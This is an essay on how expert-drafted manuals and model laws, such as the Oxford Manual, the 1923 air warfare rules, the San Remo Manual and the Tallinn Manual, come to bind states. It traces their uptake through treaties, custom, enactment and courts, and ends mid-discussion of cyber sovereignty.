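# Do expert-drafted manuals and model laws become binding rules for new technology?

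## How a text written by experts can become law

Lawyers, engineers and other specialists often write rules for a new technology before any government does. They publish manuals, draft articles, codes and model laws that look much like legislation, with numbered articles, definitions and exceptions. An expert draft is a text in the form of legal rules whose authors cannot themselves make law. When it first appears, it is at most soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct without legal force. It becomes binding only when somebody with lawmaking power gives it legal force, so that even a party that would rather not comply has a legal duty to do so. How often does this happen, by what means, and after how long?

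In 1887 the Institute of International Law, a private society of scholars, adopted a draft on river navigation. It put the boundary between two states on a river along the thalweg, defined as the median line of the channel. In 1999 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, cited that definition in deciding whether Botswana or Namibia owned a small island in the Chobe river (Jalloh, 2025, *Third report on subsidiary means for the determination of rules*). The draft itself was not binding on either country. An 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany was, and the judges used the Institute's definition to help them read it.

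### The sources of international law

Many expert drafts concern relations between states, where no parliament exists to enact them. The standard account of the sources of binding rules between states is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, under which judges apply treaties, customary international law and general principles of law. General principles are mostly rules that national legal systems share and that judges can also apply between states. According to Jalloh (2026), in *The International Law Commission’s Seventy-Sixth (2025) Session*, their best-known use is to fill gaps where treaty and custom give no clear answer.

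The end of the article also allows the judges to draw on court decisions and "the teachings of the most highly qualified publicists of the various nations" (publicists here are writers on international law). Both are only "subsidiary means" of determining what the rules are, so a scholar can help a judge find a rule that states have made but cannot create one.

In practice the Court rarely cites scholars. Jalloh reports a count by the legal scholar Sondre Torp Helmersen, who reviewed about seventy years of decisions in more than 155 cases and found seven in which the Court itself cited teachings. The river case is one of them. The count understates the influence of scholarship, since governments use it heavily in their pleadings and individual judges cite it more often in separate opinions. Among the forty writers Helmersen found cited most, the highest-ranked from the Global South is fourteenth.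 *The ILC study on teachings as subsidiary means* (Borda, Mandelbaum and Pelliconi, 2026) treats this lack of diversity as a problem for the legitimacy of relying on teachings.

The fullest recent treatment of the legal weight of expert writing comes from the International Law Commission, a body of 34 jurists. The UN General Assembly established it in 1947 to encourage "the progressive development of international law and its codification", a phrase from the UN Charter (International Law Commission (2026)). The Commission's *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025) consists of thirteen draft conclusions. Under the third, subsidiary means "are not a source of international law". Teachings "are" a subsidiary means, while the works of expert bodies only "may serve" as one. The chair of the drafting committee explained that the verbs differ because Article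 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice mentions teachings but not expert bodies (Oyarzábal (2025), in *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law*).

The Commission's general criteria for how much weight a judge should give such a work are representativeness, quality of reasoning, expertise, agreement among the authors, reception by states and others, and any official mandate. For expert bodies it adds other criteria, including the method of work and how the experts were chosen. A draft gains authority partly because states have already welcomed it, so a new draft on a new subject starts with little, however good its reasoning.

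These conclusions are themselves an unfinished expert draft. A UN cash shortage cut the Commission's 2025 session from twelve weeks to five and delayed their adoption until 2026. According to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026), the members adopted the texts on first reading on 27 April 2026 and finished the commentaries on 23 July. The General Assembly's legal committee, where governments respond to the Commission's work, began debating the annual report on 26 October (UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026)). The conclusions still need a second reading. Jalloh, who leads the project, had planned it for two years after the first, which would now mean 2028.

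### The routes to binding force

**Treaty.** Governments have to negotiate, sign and ratify a treaty, and one with many parties normally enters into force only after a set number of ratifications. Experts can ask governments to begin this process but cannot start it themselves. Even the International Law Commission, despite its official standing, can only make recommendations. *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission* (Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, 2026) lists what the Commission's statute allows it to recommend to the General Assembly: do nothing, take note of a draft, adopt it by resolution, commend it to states as the basis of a treaty, or call a conference to conclude one. A draft can stall for decades after the Assembly takes note of it, as the Commission's articles on state responsibility have since 2001. Even if a conference produces a treaty, it binds only the states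 that join it, and the state with the most advanced technology may have the best reasons to stay out.

**Custom.** Customary international law is unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as law. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) keeps these two requirements strictly separate. The first is state practice, which is what states do and say officially. The second is *opinio juris*, a state's acceptance that the law requires or permits the practice, not merely that the practice is convenient. Without that acceptance, a practice is only a usage. The commentary calls belief without practice "mere aspiration", which describes many expert drafts in their first years.

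Only states, and in some cases international organisations, can supply the practice that a customary rule requires. What a learned society does is not itself such practice, though it may help in assessing what states do. An expert draft can still be a starting point, because the International Law Commission accepts that an inquiry may begin with a written text that supposedly expresses a widespread legal conviction and then check whether practice matches it. Often it does not. In the *Asylum* case, the International Court of Justice found state practice on diplomatic asylum too fluctuating and contradictory to show a settled usage. Prohibitions are hard to establish for a different reason. If no state has used a certain weapon, that may be because states think it unlawful or because they do not have it yet. I expect this ambiguity to be normal for a technology that few states possess and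 most of those keep secret. A state that persistently objects while a custom is forming can also avoid being bound by the rule.

**Enactment.** Inside a country the path is shorter, because a legislature can adopt all or part of the text as law. Experts who want this often write a model law, which legislatures can copy with or without changes. The American equivalent, written for the states to enact, is a uniform act. The executive can sometimes make a text binding within its own powers. Francis Lieber, a professor at Columbia, wrote rules for the conduct of hostilities, and President Lincoln issued them to the Union army on 24 April 1863 as General Orders No. 100, without needing a treaty or a vote of Congress. But a legislature has no obligation to the drafters. It can leave the bill in committee, remove the most important article, or repeal the law later. Its laws also generally apply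 only within its own territory, so a model law meant to create uniform rules needs many legislatures to enact it without changing it.

**Courts.** In a common-law country, where judges make part of the law through their decisions, a high court can adopt a rule from an expert text as the law of the jurisdiction, and lower courts must then follow it. The rule usually comes from a restatement, a text presented as setting out existing law in the form of rules. But a court can adopt the rule only when two parties bring a dispute that depends on it. Even then, the judges may prefer another rule, or the legislature may overturn their choice.

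International judges have less power of this kind, because their decisions ordinarily create no binding precedent. Some have still relied heavily on expert texts. In 1960 an arbitral commission hearing a Greek claim against West Germany credited a four-year-old resolution of the Institute of International Law, on the use of a treaty's drafting records, with "a decisive advance in international law". In October 1999 New Zealand's refugee appeals authority used guidelines on refugee protection that a group at Michigan had published that year, reasoning that such collective wisdom "cannot be lightly ignored". Jalloh cites both cases. These short delays suggest that the century between the Heidelberg draft and the river judgment was due as much to the scarcity of river disputes as to any reluctance among judges.

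A draft can also gain legal force by reference, without being copied out. A statute may require companies to follow a named standard, a trade agreement may oblige its parties to keep their laws consistent with a model law, and a contract may include a code in its terms, though this binds only the parties to the contract. The draft has force only because the legislature, governments or contracting parties chose to refer to it, so the exact wording of the reference matters. "Shall comply with" creates a much stronger duty than "shall take into account". A reference to one edition does not cover the next, which is a nuisance where the technology changes every year. Referring to whatever edition is latest avoids this but lets a private body make law, which some constitutions limit.

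### Who holds the pen

Independent experts answer to no government for what they write, though an outside body may propose the project. The Institute of International Law chooses its own subjects, while the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence invited experts to write the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations. Such groups can work quickly and write rules that a foreign ministry would never have proposed. But when they finish, no government has agreed to any of the text.

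Experts with an official mandate, unlike those without one, have a known recipient for their text, though the recipient may not act on it. Members of the International Law Commission sit in a personal capacity and, at least formally, take no instructions, but the General Assembly elects them, receives their reports and gives governments repeated chances to comment. A committee of specialists that a single government appoints to draft a bill also has an official mandate.

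At UNCITRAL, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (not to be confused with the International Law Commission), government delegates draft the texts with experts at their side. Oyarzábal does not count these texts as works of expert bodies because they result from the exercise of state functions. An UNCITRAL model law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it, but by then governments have negotiated every article, and some of the officials who will recommend it at home helped write it. A high enactment rate for these texts is therefore weaker evidence of what experts can achieve alone.

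The International Law Commission considered distinguishing private expert bodies from public ones in its draft conclusions but decided against it. Members thought the line was hard to draw (the International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, is a hybrid) and preferred to look at the quality of the work. That seems sensible for a judge weighing a text, but it leaves out too much to predict whether the text will become law, because a good draft with no government behind it still has to win government support.

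### Restating the law and proposing it

Lawyers distinguish *lex lata*, the law as it is, from *lex ferenda*, the law as someone thinks it should be. A drafter who restates *lex lata* claims that the duty already exists and that the new text only makes it easier to find. If that claim is right, a court can apply the rule immediately, but someone must adopt a *lex ferenda* proposal before a court can apply it. Drafters may be tempted to present a proposal as existing law, and a government that dislikes a rule may be tempted to call an accurate restatement a proposal.

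The International Law Commission's mandate covers both codifying existing international law and developing new law. Its members spent years disputing which of these they were doing in a draft article on the immunity of state officials from prosecution in foreign courts. The article removed immunity for official acts in cases of genocide, torture and other international crimes. The members adopted it provisionally in 2017 by 21 votes to 8, with one abstention, and did so again on 28 April 2026 by 23 to 4, with three abstentions. According to a critical post on Völkerrechtsblog, the main objection is that too little state practice supports the article and that the Commission has "smuggled" *lex ferenda* (the law as it ought to be) into the legal system.

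Evgeny Zagaynov, the Russian member, supported the objection with figures. By his count, 54 state delegations had addressed the article in the General Assembly's legal committee; 8 said it reflected customary law and 15 said it did not. The figures come from Fedorov and colleagues, who worked as his assistants. Jalloh, a member who wanted the article to cover more crimes, reports in his account of the 2025 session that there was wider support among states for keeping and expanding it than for deleting it. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can want a rule without believing that it is already law, and by Zagaynov's count 31 of the 54 delegations took neither side on that point. Claudio Grossman Guiloff, the member in charge of the project, saw merit in not specifying in the commentary which provisions were existing law and which were new, since the whole set was meant as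 the basis for a treaty. That makes the text easier to finish, but it leaves the next judge who reads the article to decide whether it reflects customary law.

Existing law is even harder to separate from the experts' own ideas when a technology is new, because there may be no practice about the technology itself. The experts then take an older, broader rule and work out what it requires in the new setting. The International Law Commission allows some deduction from general rules that rest on practice, as an aid "to be employed with caution". A single numbered article in a manual can therefore combine a broad rule that is undoubtedly law with an application to the new technology that is the experts' own idea.

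### A scale of uptake

A five-step scale of uptake provides a common measure for comparing treaties, court rulings and state statutes. Suppose a private group of aviation lawyers publishes a rule requiring delivery drone operators to keep each drone's flight log for two years and show it to anyone the drone injures.

| Step | Meaning | What happens to the drone rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignored | Nobody outside the group takes it up. |
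| 1 | Discussed | A parliamentary committee questions the authors, and drone makers object to the cost. |
| 2 | Used as authority by officials or courts | A judge in an injury case cites the rule as evidence of what a careful operator does. |
| 3 | Enacted, made a treaty or accepted as custom | Parliament writes the rule into its aviation act. |
| 4 | Enforced against an unwilling party | An operator refuses to show a log, and a court fines it and orders disclosure. |

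The Heidelberg draft is at step 2 because judges in the river case used it but drew the duty from another source. A rule can skip steps. If a supreme court adopts the drone rule as the law of the land and applies it to an operator who contested it, the rule moves from step 1 to step 4 in a single judgment. A rule can also stay at step 3 permanently, since many treaties and statutes have never been seriously tested.

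A score means little unless the reader knows whom it covers. A contract can take a rule to step 4 between two companies and leave it at 0 for everyone else, and a small country's statute can put the rule at 3 there and perhaps at 1 in the country next door. Similarity between a draft and a law also doesn't prove that the law came from the draft. Parliament might have thought of flight logs on its own, so the draft gets the score only if there is evidence connecting the two, such as copied wording, a minister's explanatory note or a citation in a judgment.

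## Manuals on the laws of war before the internet

### The Oxford Manual

In September 1880 the Institute of International Law met at Oxford and unanimously approved *The Laws of War on Land*, a short code better known as the Oxford Manual. Gustave Moynier, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), had written most of it. The Institute thought a treaty "premature or at least very difficult to obtain", so it offered the code to governments as a basis for their own legislation. It claimed to have written down only the accepted ideas of the age.

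The manual did poorly as a model for legislation, since only Argentina and Serbia adopted it as national law. Its reputation rests on its influence on the Hague Regulations, the rules on land warfare that governments annexed to a treaty in 1899 and revised in 1907. The American military lawyer George B. Davis, in *Working Memoranda*, traced the Regulations "in great part" to the Institute's manual.

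The Institute of International Law probably deserves less credit for the 1899 Hague rules than their resemblance to its Oxford Manual suggests. In 1874, at the Russian emperor's suggestion, government delegates met in Brussels and drafted a declaration on the laws of war, which their governments never ratified. The Institute built on this draft, and Russia named it as the text to revise in its programme for the 1899 conference. A Hague rule that resembles the Oxford Manual may therefore have come straight from the Brussels draft. Comparing the Hague rules with the two earlier texts helps identify the source only where those texts differ.

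| Subject | Brussels, 1874 | Oxford, 1880 | Hague, 1899 and 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When volunteers count as lawful fighters | Four conditions: a responsible commander, a visible emblem, arms carried openly, obedience to the laws of war | The first three conditions only; obedience is a separate duty of every force | The same four conditions as Brussels |
| Local law under occupation | The occupier keeps it unless change is necessary | Nearly the same words as Brussels | The occupier respects it "unless absolutely prevented" |
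| Captured spies | The captor tries and treats them under its own army's laws | No punishment before a court has given judgment | No punishment without a trial |

The Hague rule on volunteers clearly follows the Brussels text. The Hague rule on occupation does too, since it opens with a phrase about authority passing into the occupier's hands that appears in the Brussels text but not in the Oxford one. The Hague wording is closer to the Oxford text only on spies, and the Brussels delegates had already required a trial for them.

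The rules common to these texts reached step 3 on the scale of uptake in 1899, nineteen years after the Oxford meeting. The revised version, the *Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), entered into force in January 1910. The rules reached step 4 in 1946, 66 years after the meeting, when the Nuremberg tribunal convicted German leaders of war crimes. Some of the countries at war had never joined the treaty, but the judges held that its rules had become custom by 1939. Most of this success is due to a text that states had drafted. The Institute contributed by keeping a stalled government draft in circulation, in a form soldiers could read, until governments were ready to negotiate again.

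### The air warfare rules of 1923

The delegates of 1907 banned the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means", with balloons in mind. But as the Peace Palace Library's *Air Warfare and International Law* points out, no treaty prohibited indiscriminate bombardment of civilians in a defended town. Bombers exposed these civilians to attack anywhere, not only near the front, where artillery could reach them.

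In 1922 the Washington Conference on the Limitation of Armaments called for a commission of jurists to write rules for aircraft and radio in war. The commission sat at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923. Its members were much closer to governments than Moynier's colleagues had been. The U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* include a draft that American army officers prepared for the meeting, which the War Department approved as its own view.

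The finished text, the Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), deals with bombing in Articles 22 to 26. Article 22 bans bombing to terrorise civilians, to destroy private property of no military character, or to injure non-combatants. Under Article 24, aircraft may bomb only a military objective, one whose destruction would give the attacker a "distinct military advantage". The article limits these objectives to troops, military works and depots, important and well-known arms factories, and transport lines in military use. Away from the fighting on land, aircraft must not attack an objective if they cannot hit it without indiscriminately bombing civilians. Near the fighting, they may bomb a town if the concentration of troops there is important enough to justify the danger to civilians.

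The mixture of a general definition and a list came from a disagreement among the drafters. The British proposed the term "military objective". The Americans had brought a list of permitted targets and complained that the British term left too much to the individual commander.

No government ratified the rules, and governments never jointly explained why. The duty to abstain was probably the greatest obstacle, because it would have protected many factories inside cities, the targets that made long-range bombers worth buying. In 1928 Hugh Trenchard, head of the Royal Air Force, accepted that bombing a city solely to terrorise its people was illegitimate, but he defended bombing that would frighten munitions workers away from their jobs. Britain and France were also using aircraft against rebels in Iraq and Syria, and had little reason to limit a weapon that their opponents there did not have.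 The U.S. Naval Institute's *Air Bombardment Regulation* (1934) recommended the rules only as the best thinking available for a future treaty, and noted that they never define aerial bombardment.

When war began in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked both sides not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed, on condition that their enemies did the same. German aircraft bombed Warsaw that month, and later Rotterdam and London. In February 1942 the British Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, above all industrial workers, and in March 1945 American bombers burned much of Tokyo. After the war the Nuremberg tribunal convicted nobody for bombing cities, which the Allies had done on a larger scale than the defendants. No treaty was in force and state practice contradicted the 1923 rules, so it would be hard to argue that they bound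 anyone during the war.

Courts and governments later returned to the rules. In 1963 the Tokyo District Court, hearing a claim by survivors of the atomic bombings, acknowledged that the rules had never become a treaty but treated them as authoritative on air warfare. It found the bombings unlawful but awarded the survivors nothing. In 1977 governments adopted Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims and contains several of the commission's ideas. The Protocol defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a "definite military advantage"; the 1923 rules said "distinct military advantage". It bans attacks whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians. It also bans area bombing, which treats several separate targets in a city as a single target.

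The Protocol is looser in other respects. It drops the closed list and replaces the flat duty to abstain with a rule that an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The 1923 jurists had allowed this kind of balancing only near the front.

The rules were thus at step 1 from the start and at step 2 by 1963, after 40 years. The definition of a target and the ban on terror attacks reached step 3 in 1977, after 54 years. The ban on terror attacks reached step 4 in 2003, after 80 years, when the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted a Bosnian Serb general, Stanislav Galić, over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo. The judges relied on the Protocol and the case did not involve aircraft, so the 1923 jurists deserve only indirect credit. The ICRC goes further in its casebook on the law of war, describing large parts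 of the unratified rules as custom binding on every state. That is an assessment of the law today, after two generations of other treaties and practice, and it does not show that the draft was law when cities were being bombed.

### The San Remo Manual and national military manuals

Additional Protocol I covers attacks from ships against targets on land but mostly does not cover fighting between ships. The treaties on naval warfare dated largely from before the First World War. From 1988 to 1994 the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, a private body in Italy, brought together lawyers and naval officers to restate the law in the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994).

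Arne Willy Dahl, a retired head of Norway's military legal service who took part, describes the method in a policy brief of April 2026. Selected experts wrote papers and proposed rules, others sent comments, and the group argued over the wording at a yearly meeting. The manual lists 57 participants, though only about a dozen attended throughout. Employers paid for many of them to attend, and the Norwegian shipowners' association helped to pay for the 1991 meeting in Norway. Each numbered rule has a commentary, a layout later copied in the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations.

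The participants described their work as a restatement "together with some progressive development". The most important development was to apply the Protocol's rules on targets, including its definition of a military objective, to war at sea. Dahl recalls that the experts took for granted that such general principles applied beyond the treaty's strict scope.

The text then entered official instructions through national military manuals, the handbooks on the law of war that defence ministries issue to their own forces. Compilers of these manuals had long borrowed from scholars. The U.S. Army's *Rules of Land Warfare* (1914) acknowledges special use of a British handbook co-written by the scholar Lassa Oppenheim and of Nagao Ariga's book on the Russo-Japanese War. National manuals matter because they officially set out how a state understands the law, which makes them evidence of custom, and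 because they reach the people who do the fighting. According to Dahl, an ordinary soldier may see an international manual as the opinion of distant academics, while a national one is more like an order from a superior.

Canada adopted the San Remo text quickly. The naval chapter of its 2001 manual on the law of armed conflict (the *Canadian LOAC Manual*) cites a San Remo paragraph by number under nearly every rule. In *Commentary-Maritime and Coalition Operations*, Jean-Guy Perron, a Canadian military lawyer, reports that after the attacks of September 2001 Canadian warships followed San Remo principles when they stopped and searched vessels for members of the Taliban and al Qaeda. The Canadian manual also cites the Institute of International Law's 1913 manual on naval war, then 88 years old, as authority for a ban on certain kinds of ammunition.

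The British were more selective. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2004) the naval chapter repeats San Remo wording where possible, and the ministry explains that it changed the text where it was unclear or did not reflect British practice. Some of the changes are substantial:

- San Remo prohibits a blockade whose "sole purpose" is to starve civilians, and Canada copied the phrase. The British version prohibits any blockade intended to starve them, which is stricter.
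- The British text has an extra paragraph calling maritime exclusion zones a legitimate means of self-defence. Britain had declared such a zone around the Falkland Islands in 1982 and announced that it would treat any unauthorised ship inside as hostile.
- San Remo requires a court to rule on captured merchant ships. Britain, which has not used such courts for many years, notes that a captured ship may simply become government property.

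Even where national manuals copied San Remo, they did so inconsistently. San Remo bans environmental damage that is both militarily unnecessary and wanton. The British manual's air and naval chapters cite the same San Remo paragraph, but the air chapter keeps both conditions and the naval chapter omits wantonness. San Remo also protects ships built to clean up pollution, a category that Britain kept and Canada left out.

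Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg reported in *The Current State of the Law of Naval Warfare* (2006) that a considerable number of states had put most of the San Remo rules into their manuals or naval instructions. He also recorded growing complaints from naval officers and lawyers that the rules on blockades and zones were outdated and hindered operations against terrorists. He answered that the critics had misread the manual's scope, since it governs only armed conflicts between states and those operations had other legal grounds. The Canadian searches suggest that navies did not always distinguish between the two either.

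### A rival manual

Work on updating the San Remo Manual began in 2019, but the pandemic interrupted it in 2020 and the money ran out in 2023. The experts started again with new funding through the Norwegian Red Cross and with the ICRC in a leading role. The renewed process opened with a meeting in San Remo in September 2025, according to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's announcement, *San Remo Manual update process launched at the Institute*. In April 2026 Dahl was still waiting to see how the new text would relate to the old one.

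Some experts had left by then, including Heintschel von Heinegg. In the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024), he attributes the departures to the slow pace and the tight limits on changing the numbered rules. The group that left wrote *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, published in 2023 and revised in 2025, which its editors present only as a restatement of existing law. It had nine authors, took little more than two years and has no numbered rules that need unanimous consent.

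The dispute was partly about new technology. Only a warship may lawfully attack, search or capture other vessels, and many in the update group opposed counting certain uncrewed craft as warships. The Newport Manual concludes that any state may designate an uncrewed vessel as a warship, because the old treaties were meant to ensure military discipline, not to require people on board.

The other part concerned rules that San Remo's drafters had presented as law. Under paragraph 102(b), a blockade is unlawful if the expected damage to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The Newport Manual denies that this rule is customary law, because a blockade is not an attack and the Protocol's balancing test applies only to attacks. It also rejects the special protection for pollution-control ships and treats the limits on environmental damage as binding only on parties to the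 relevant treaties. Mantı (2025), in *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, also traces the new manual partly to doubts about whether San Remo stated existing law or humanitarian aspirations.

The evidence on the blockade rule is mixed. Canada and Britain put it in their manuals, but both had joined Additional Protocol I, where the idea comes from. The United States, the strongest naval power, has not joined the protocol. Two manuals also fall far short of general practice. Dahl, who helped write the San Remo Manual, concedes that the experts on the law of war no longer agree, and a government that dislikes a San Remo rule can now cite other experts against it.

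The San Remo Manual reached step 2 by 2001, within seven years, and has remained in use as an authority. A UN inquiry relied on it in 2011 when judging Israel's naval blockade of Gaza, and Norway's naval academy trains cadets with it. Many of its rules are binding, but some of those were binding before the manual, such as the limits on drifting mines, which come from a 1907 treaty. Whether the rules it added, such as the blockade test and the protection of pollution-control ships, have reached step 3 is still disputed after more than thirty years.

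## The Tallinn Manual on cyber operations

In April and May 2007, attackers spent about three weeks overwhelming the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries. No treaty dealt specifically with what one state may do to another state's computers. The following year, the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) opened in Tallinn, the Estonian capital, and in 2009 it invited a group of lawyers to work out how the existing law of war applied to cyber operations. The group, led by Michael Schmitt, a professor at the U.S. Naval War College, produced the first Tallinn Manual, which was published in 2013 and contains 95 rules.

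That edition dealt with cyber operations serious enough to count as a use of force, justify self-defence or form part of an armed conflict, which few governments ever face. The second edition, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* of 2017, has 154 rules and adds the incidents that governments face every day, such as the theft of data from a ministry. It therefore covers much of peacetime international law, including sovereignty, human rights, diplomatic relations and outer space. The CCDCOE says nineteen experts wrote it. The first group came almost entirely from NATO countries and their close partners, while the second included members from China and Thailand.

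### Unanimous rules, divided commentary

The experts wrote rules with commentaries, as the San Remo group had done. They included a rule only if all of them accepted its wording. If they disagreed about what the rule required in practice, the commentary recorded the majority and minority views. This made agreement easier, but it moved many of the hardest questions out of the rules.

Rule 4, for example, forbids states to carry out cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, which is its exclusive authority over its own territory. Applying the rule requires knowing what counts as a violation. According to the commentary, interference with a private company's computers violates sovereignty only if it at least stops them from working properly, but the experts could not agree on how serious the malfunction had to be. On government computers, by contrast, changing or deleting data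 can violate sovereignty if it interferes with a function that only a state performs, such as diplomacy or national defence.

For the second edition, the Dutch foreign ministry invited delegations from more than fifty states and international organisations to The Hague to comment on drafts. Their comments were unofficial, and the experts could disregard them. Estonia's president and the Dutch foreign minister each wrote a foreword, which showed goodwill but did not commit either country to any of the 154 rules.

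The CCDCOE says that the manual, often called NATO's, represents only the views of its authors and not those of NATO, the centre or the centre's sponsoring countries. NATO accredits the centre, but the centre is outside the alliance's chain of command. No NATO body adopted the text, and a NATO member can reject any part of it without breaking a commitment to its allies.

Work on a third edition is under way. The CCDCOE has invited experts around the world to suggest changes to the rules and commentary in light of what states have done since 2017. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced that two of its scholars had contributed material on settling cyber disputes peacefully, presumably for the new edition (*Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual*, 2025). The centre's page on the manual still did not mention a third edition in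 September 2025, and none appears to have come out since, so the 2017 text is the one to assess.

### Eleven cyber operations

The best-known test of the manual is *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018) by Dan Efrony, formerly the Israeli army's chief lawyer, and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They examined eleven cyber operations that took place after the first edition. For each one, they looked at whether the states involved had referred to their rights and duties under international law as the manual describes them, even without naming it, and whether their reactions were compatible with its rules. They could then classify a state as accepting the rules, rejecting them or waiting to see.

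Governments gave the experts few legal statements to work from, even after the best-known attacks of those years. In late 2014 hackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures and published its internal emails. The United States blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions, but President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism", which is not a category of international law. After the theft of Democratic Party emails in 2016, he expelled 35 Russian diplomats and spoke of international norms of behaviour, without identifying a legal rule that Russia had broken. In February 2018 Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and accused it of disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty. Three months later the British government said that sovereignty was not a rule that a cyber operation could break.

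The accused governments said even less about the law. North Korea and Russia denied involvement, so they took no position on whether the operations were lawful. A state that admits an operation and defends it as lawful shows how it understands the rule, and the International Court of Justice has held that pleading an exception to a rule tends to confirm the rule.

Efrony and Shany found, first, that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules. They identified a gap between the rules and how states responded to attacks, and noted complaints that the rules neglected important state interests and did not reflect every state's views. Second, they found that states differed in how much legal certainty they wanted in cyberspace. Some followed what they called a "policy of optionality", keeping the choice of whether to treat an incident as a legal matter. Third, they found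 that states might come to view the rules more favourably as the need to respond to attacks together increased.

The second finding is the best supported because silence about the law is easy to observe, but the reason for the silence is harder to determine. A government may keep quiet because it rejects the rule, because it cannot prove who was responsible without exposing its sources, or because it does the same thing to others. The study could not tell from public statements alone which explanation applied, and "unclear" was probably the strongest conclusion the evidence supported.

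### What was the study measuring?

The study drew several replies in the same journal. Boer's *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* objects more to the study's question than to its answer. A government lawyer briefing a minister needs to know what the law is today, so a book that calls itself a manual for such lawyers has to claim that it states existing law (*lex lata*), whether or not it always does. Schmitt made that claim, saying there was "no effort to progressively develop the law", and dated it to June 2012 for the first edition and June 2016 for the second.

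In Boer's view, Efrony and Shany accepted this description of the manual too readily. They left out operations from before 2013, the year it was published, which makes sense only if its rules added to the duties that states already had. The starting date also lets the experts defend the manual by saying that the law has changed since. Schmitt himself expected the law to change. In a 2013 lecture he said that states would not accept some of the rules, and that the United States would certainly treat a massive cyberattack as an armed attack even if it caused no damage or injury.

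This criticism is partly right. The study combined two questions: whether governments use the manual, and whether they agree with its account of the law. The correct starting point for the first is 2013, but Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the attacks on Estonia would have been useful evidence for the second. Boer goes too far, however, in suggesting that the form of the manual largely determined the result. The form determined what critics would ask, but the same method would have led to a finding of acceptance if the United States had accused North Korea of breaking a particular Tallinn rule.

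A second reply is that states were quiet mainly because of what Mačák (2019), in *On the Shelf, But Close at Hand*, calls the "glass house dilemma". In most fields, powerful states want permissive rules and weaker states want restrictive ones. The great naval powers, for example, favoured freedom of the seas, while coastal states tried to extend their control outwards. In cyberspace, the states with the best offensive capabilities also tend to depend most on computers, so they want permissive rules when they attack and restrictive rules when others attack them.

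His example is a British statement of October 2018. The National Cyber Security Centre accused Russian military intelligence of stealing emails from a television station and of trying to break into the Foreign Office and a defence laboratory. It called the campaign a "flagrant violation of international law" but did not say which law. Under the manual's approach, copying the station's emails was probably not a violation, because the computers kept working. The attempts on the two government bodies were more likely to be violations, depending on their actual or intended effect. But Britain had already rejected the rule it would have needed to make that case. By rejecting it, Britain also gave up a basis for countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to an unlawful act against it.

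Mačák thought a global treaty on state cyber operations was unlikely by 2025, and he was right. China and Russia proposed a code of conduct in 2011 and 2015, but the United States rejected it, arguing that it would legitimise repression. The UN cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, covers crime and police cooperation but not what states may do to each other's networks.

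### National positions since 2018

Governments have since become much more willing to publish national positions, which are statements of how they think international law applies to cyber operations. The main public collection is in the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work. Its six partner institutions include the CCDCOE, the ICRC, the U.S. Naval War College and China's Wuhan University, according to the University of Exeter's *Award-winning cyber law resource has 2025 update* (2025).

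By 2025 the collection held individual positions from a little over thirty states and two common positions. The African Union's Peace and Security Council adopted the first common position in January 2024 on behalf of 55 member states, and the EU and its 27 members approved the second, a declaration, in November 2024. About twenty of the states with individual positions belong to neither union, so individual or common positions now cover roughly a hundred states. Only a handful of states had published anything comparable when Efrony and Shany were writing.

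The total depends heavily on whether a common position counts once or once for each state that approved it. Talita Dias, who co-wrote a handbook for governments preparing a position, says in the University of Exeter's announcement of it, *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions*, that the vast majority of published positions come from the Global North. That is true if one counts documents, but if one counts states, more than half are now African. However, a text that 55 governments approved together is weaker evidence of what any one of them thinks than a statement by its own foreign ministry, and some may have given it little attention. The African text also began as an expert's draft, which the international lawyer Mohamed Helal prepared at the African Union's request and member states then revised and adopted.

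### Can hacking breach sovereignty?

It is agreed that states are sovereign online as well as offline, but not whether sovereignty is itself a rule or only a principle behind more specific rules. If it is a rule, a state acts unlawfully merely by interfering with computers in another country. The best known of the more specific rules is the ban on intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters that are the other's own to decide. Much ordinary hacking coerces nobody, so a good deal of it may be lawful if sovereignty is not a rule.

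Britain took the second view in May 2018, when Attorney General Jeremy Wright said in a speech in London that current international law contained no specific rule against violating sovereignty through cyber operations. Britain repeated this in a 2021 submission to the UN. In 2022 Attorney General Suella Braverman suggested relying on the ban on intervention instead, and applied it to attacks on energy supply, medical care, economic stability and elections. Britain thus wants protection against many of the attacks that worry other states, but on a different legal basis and with a higher threshold.

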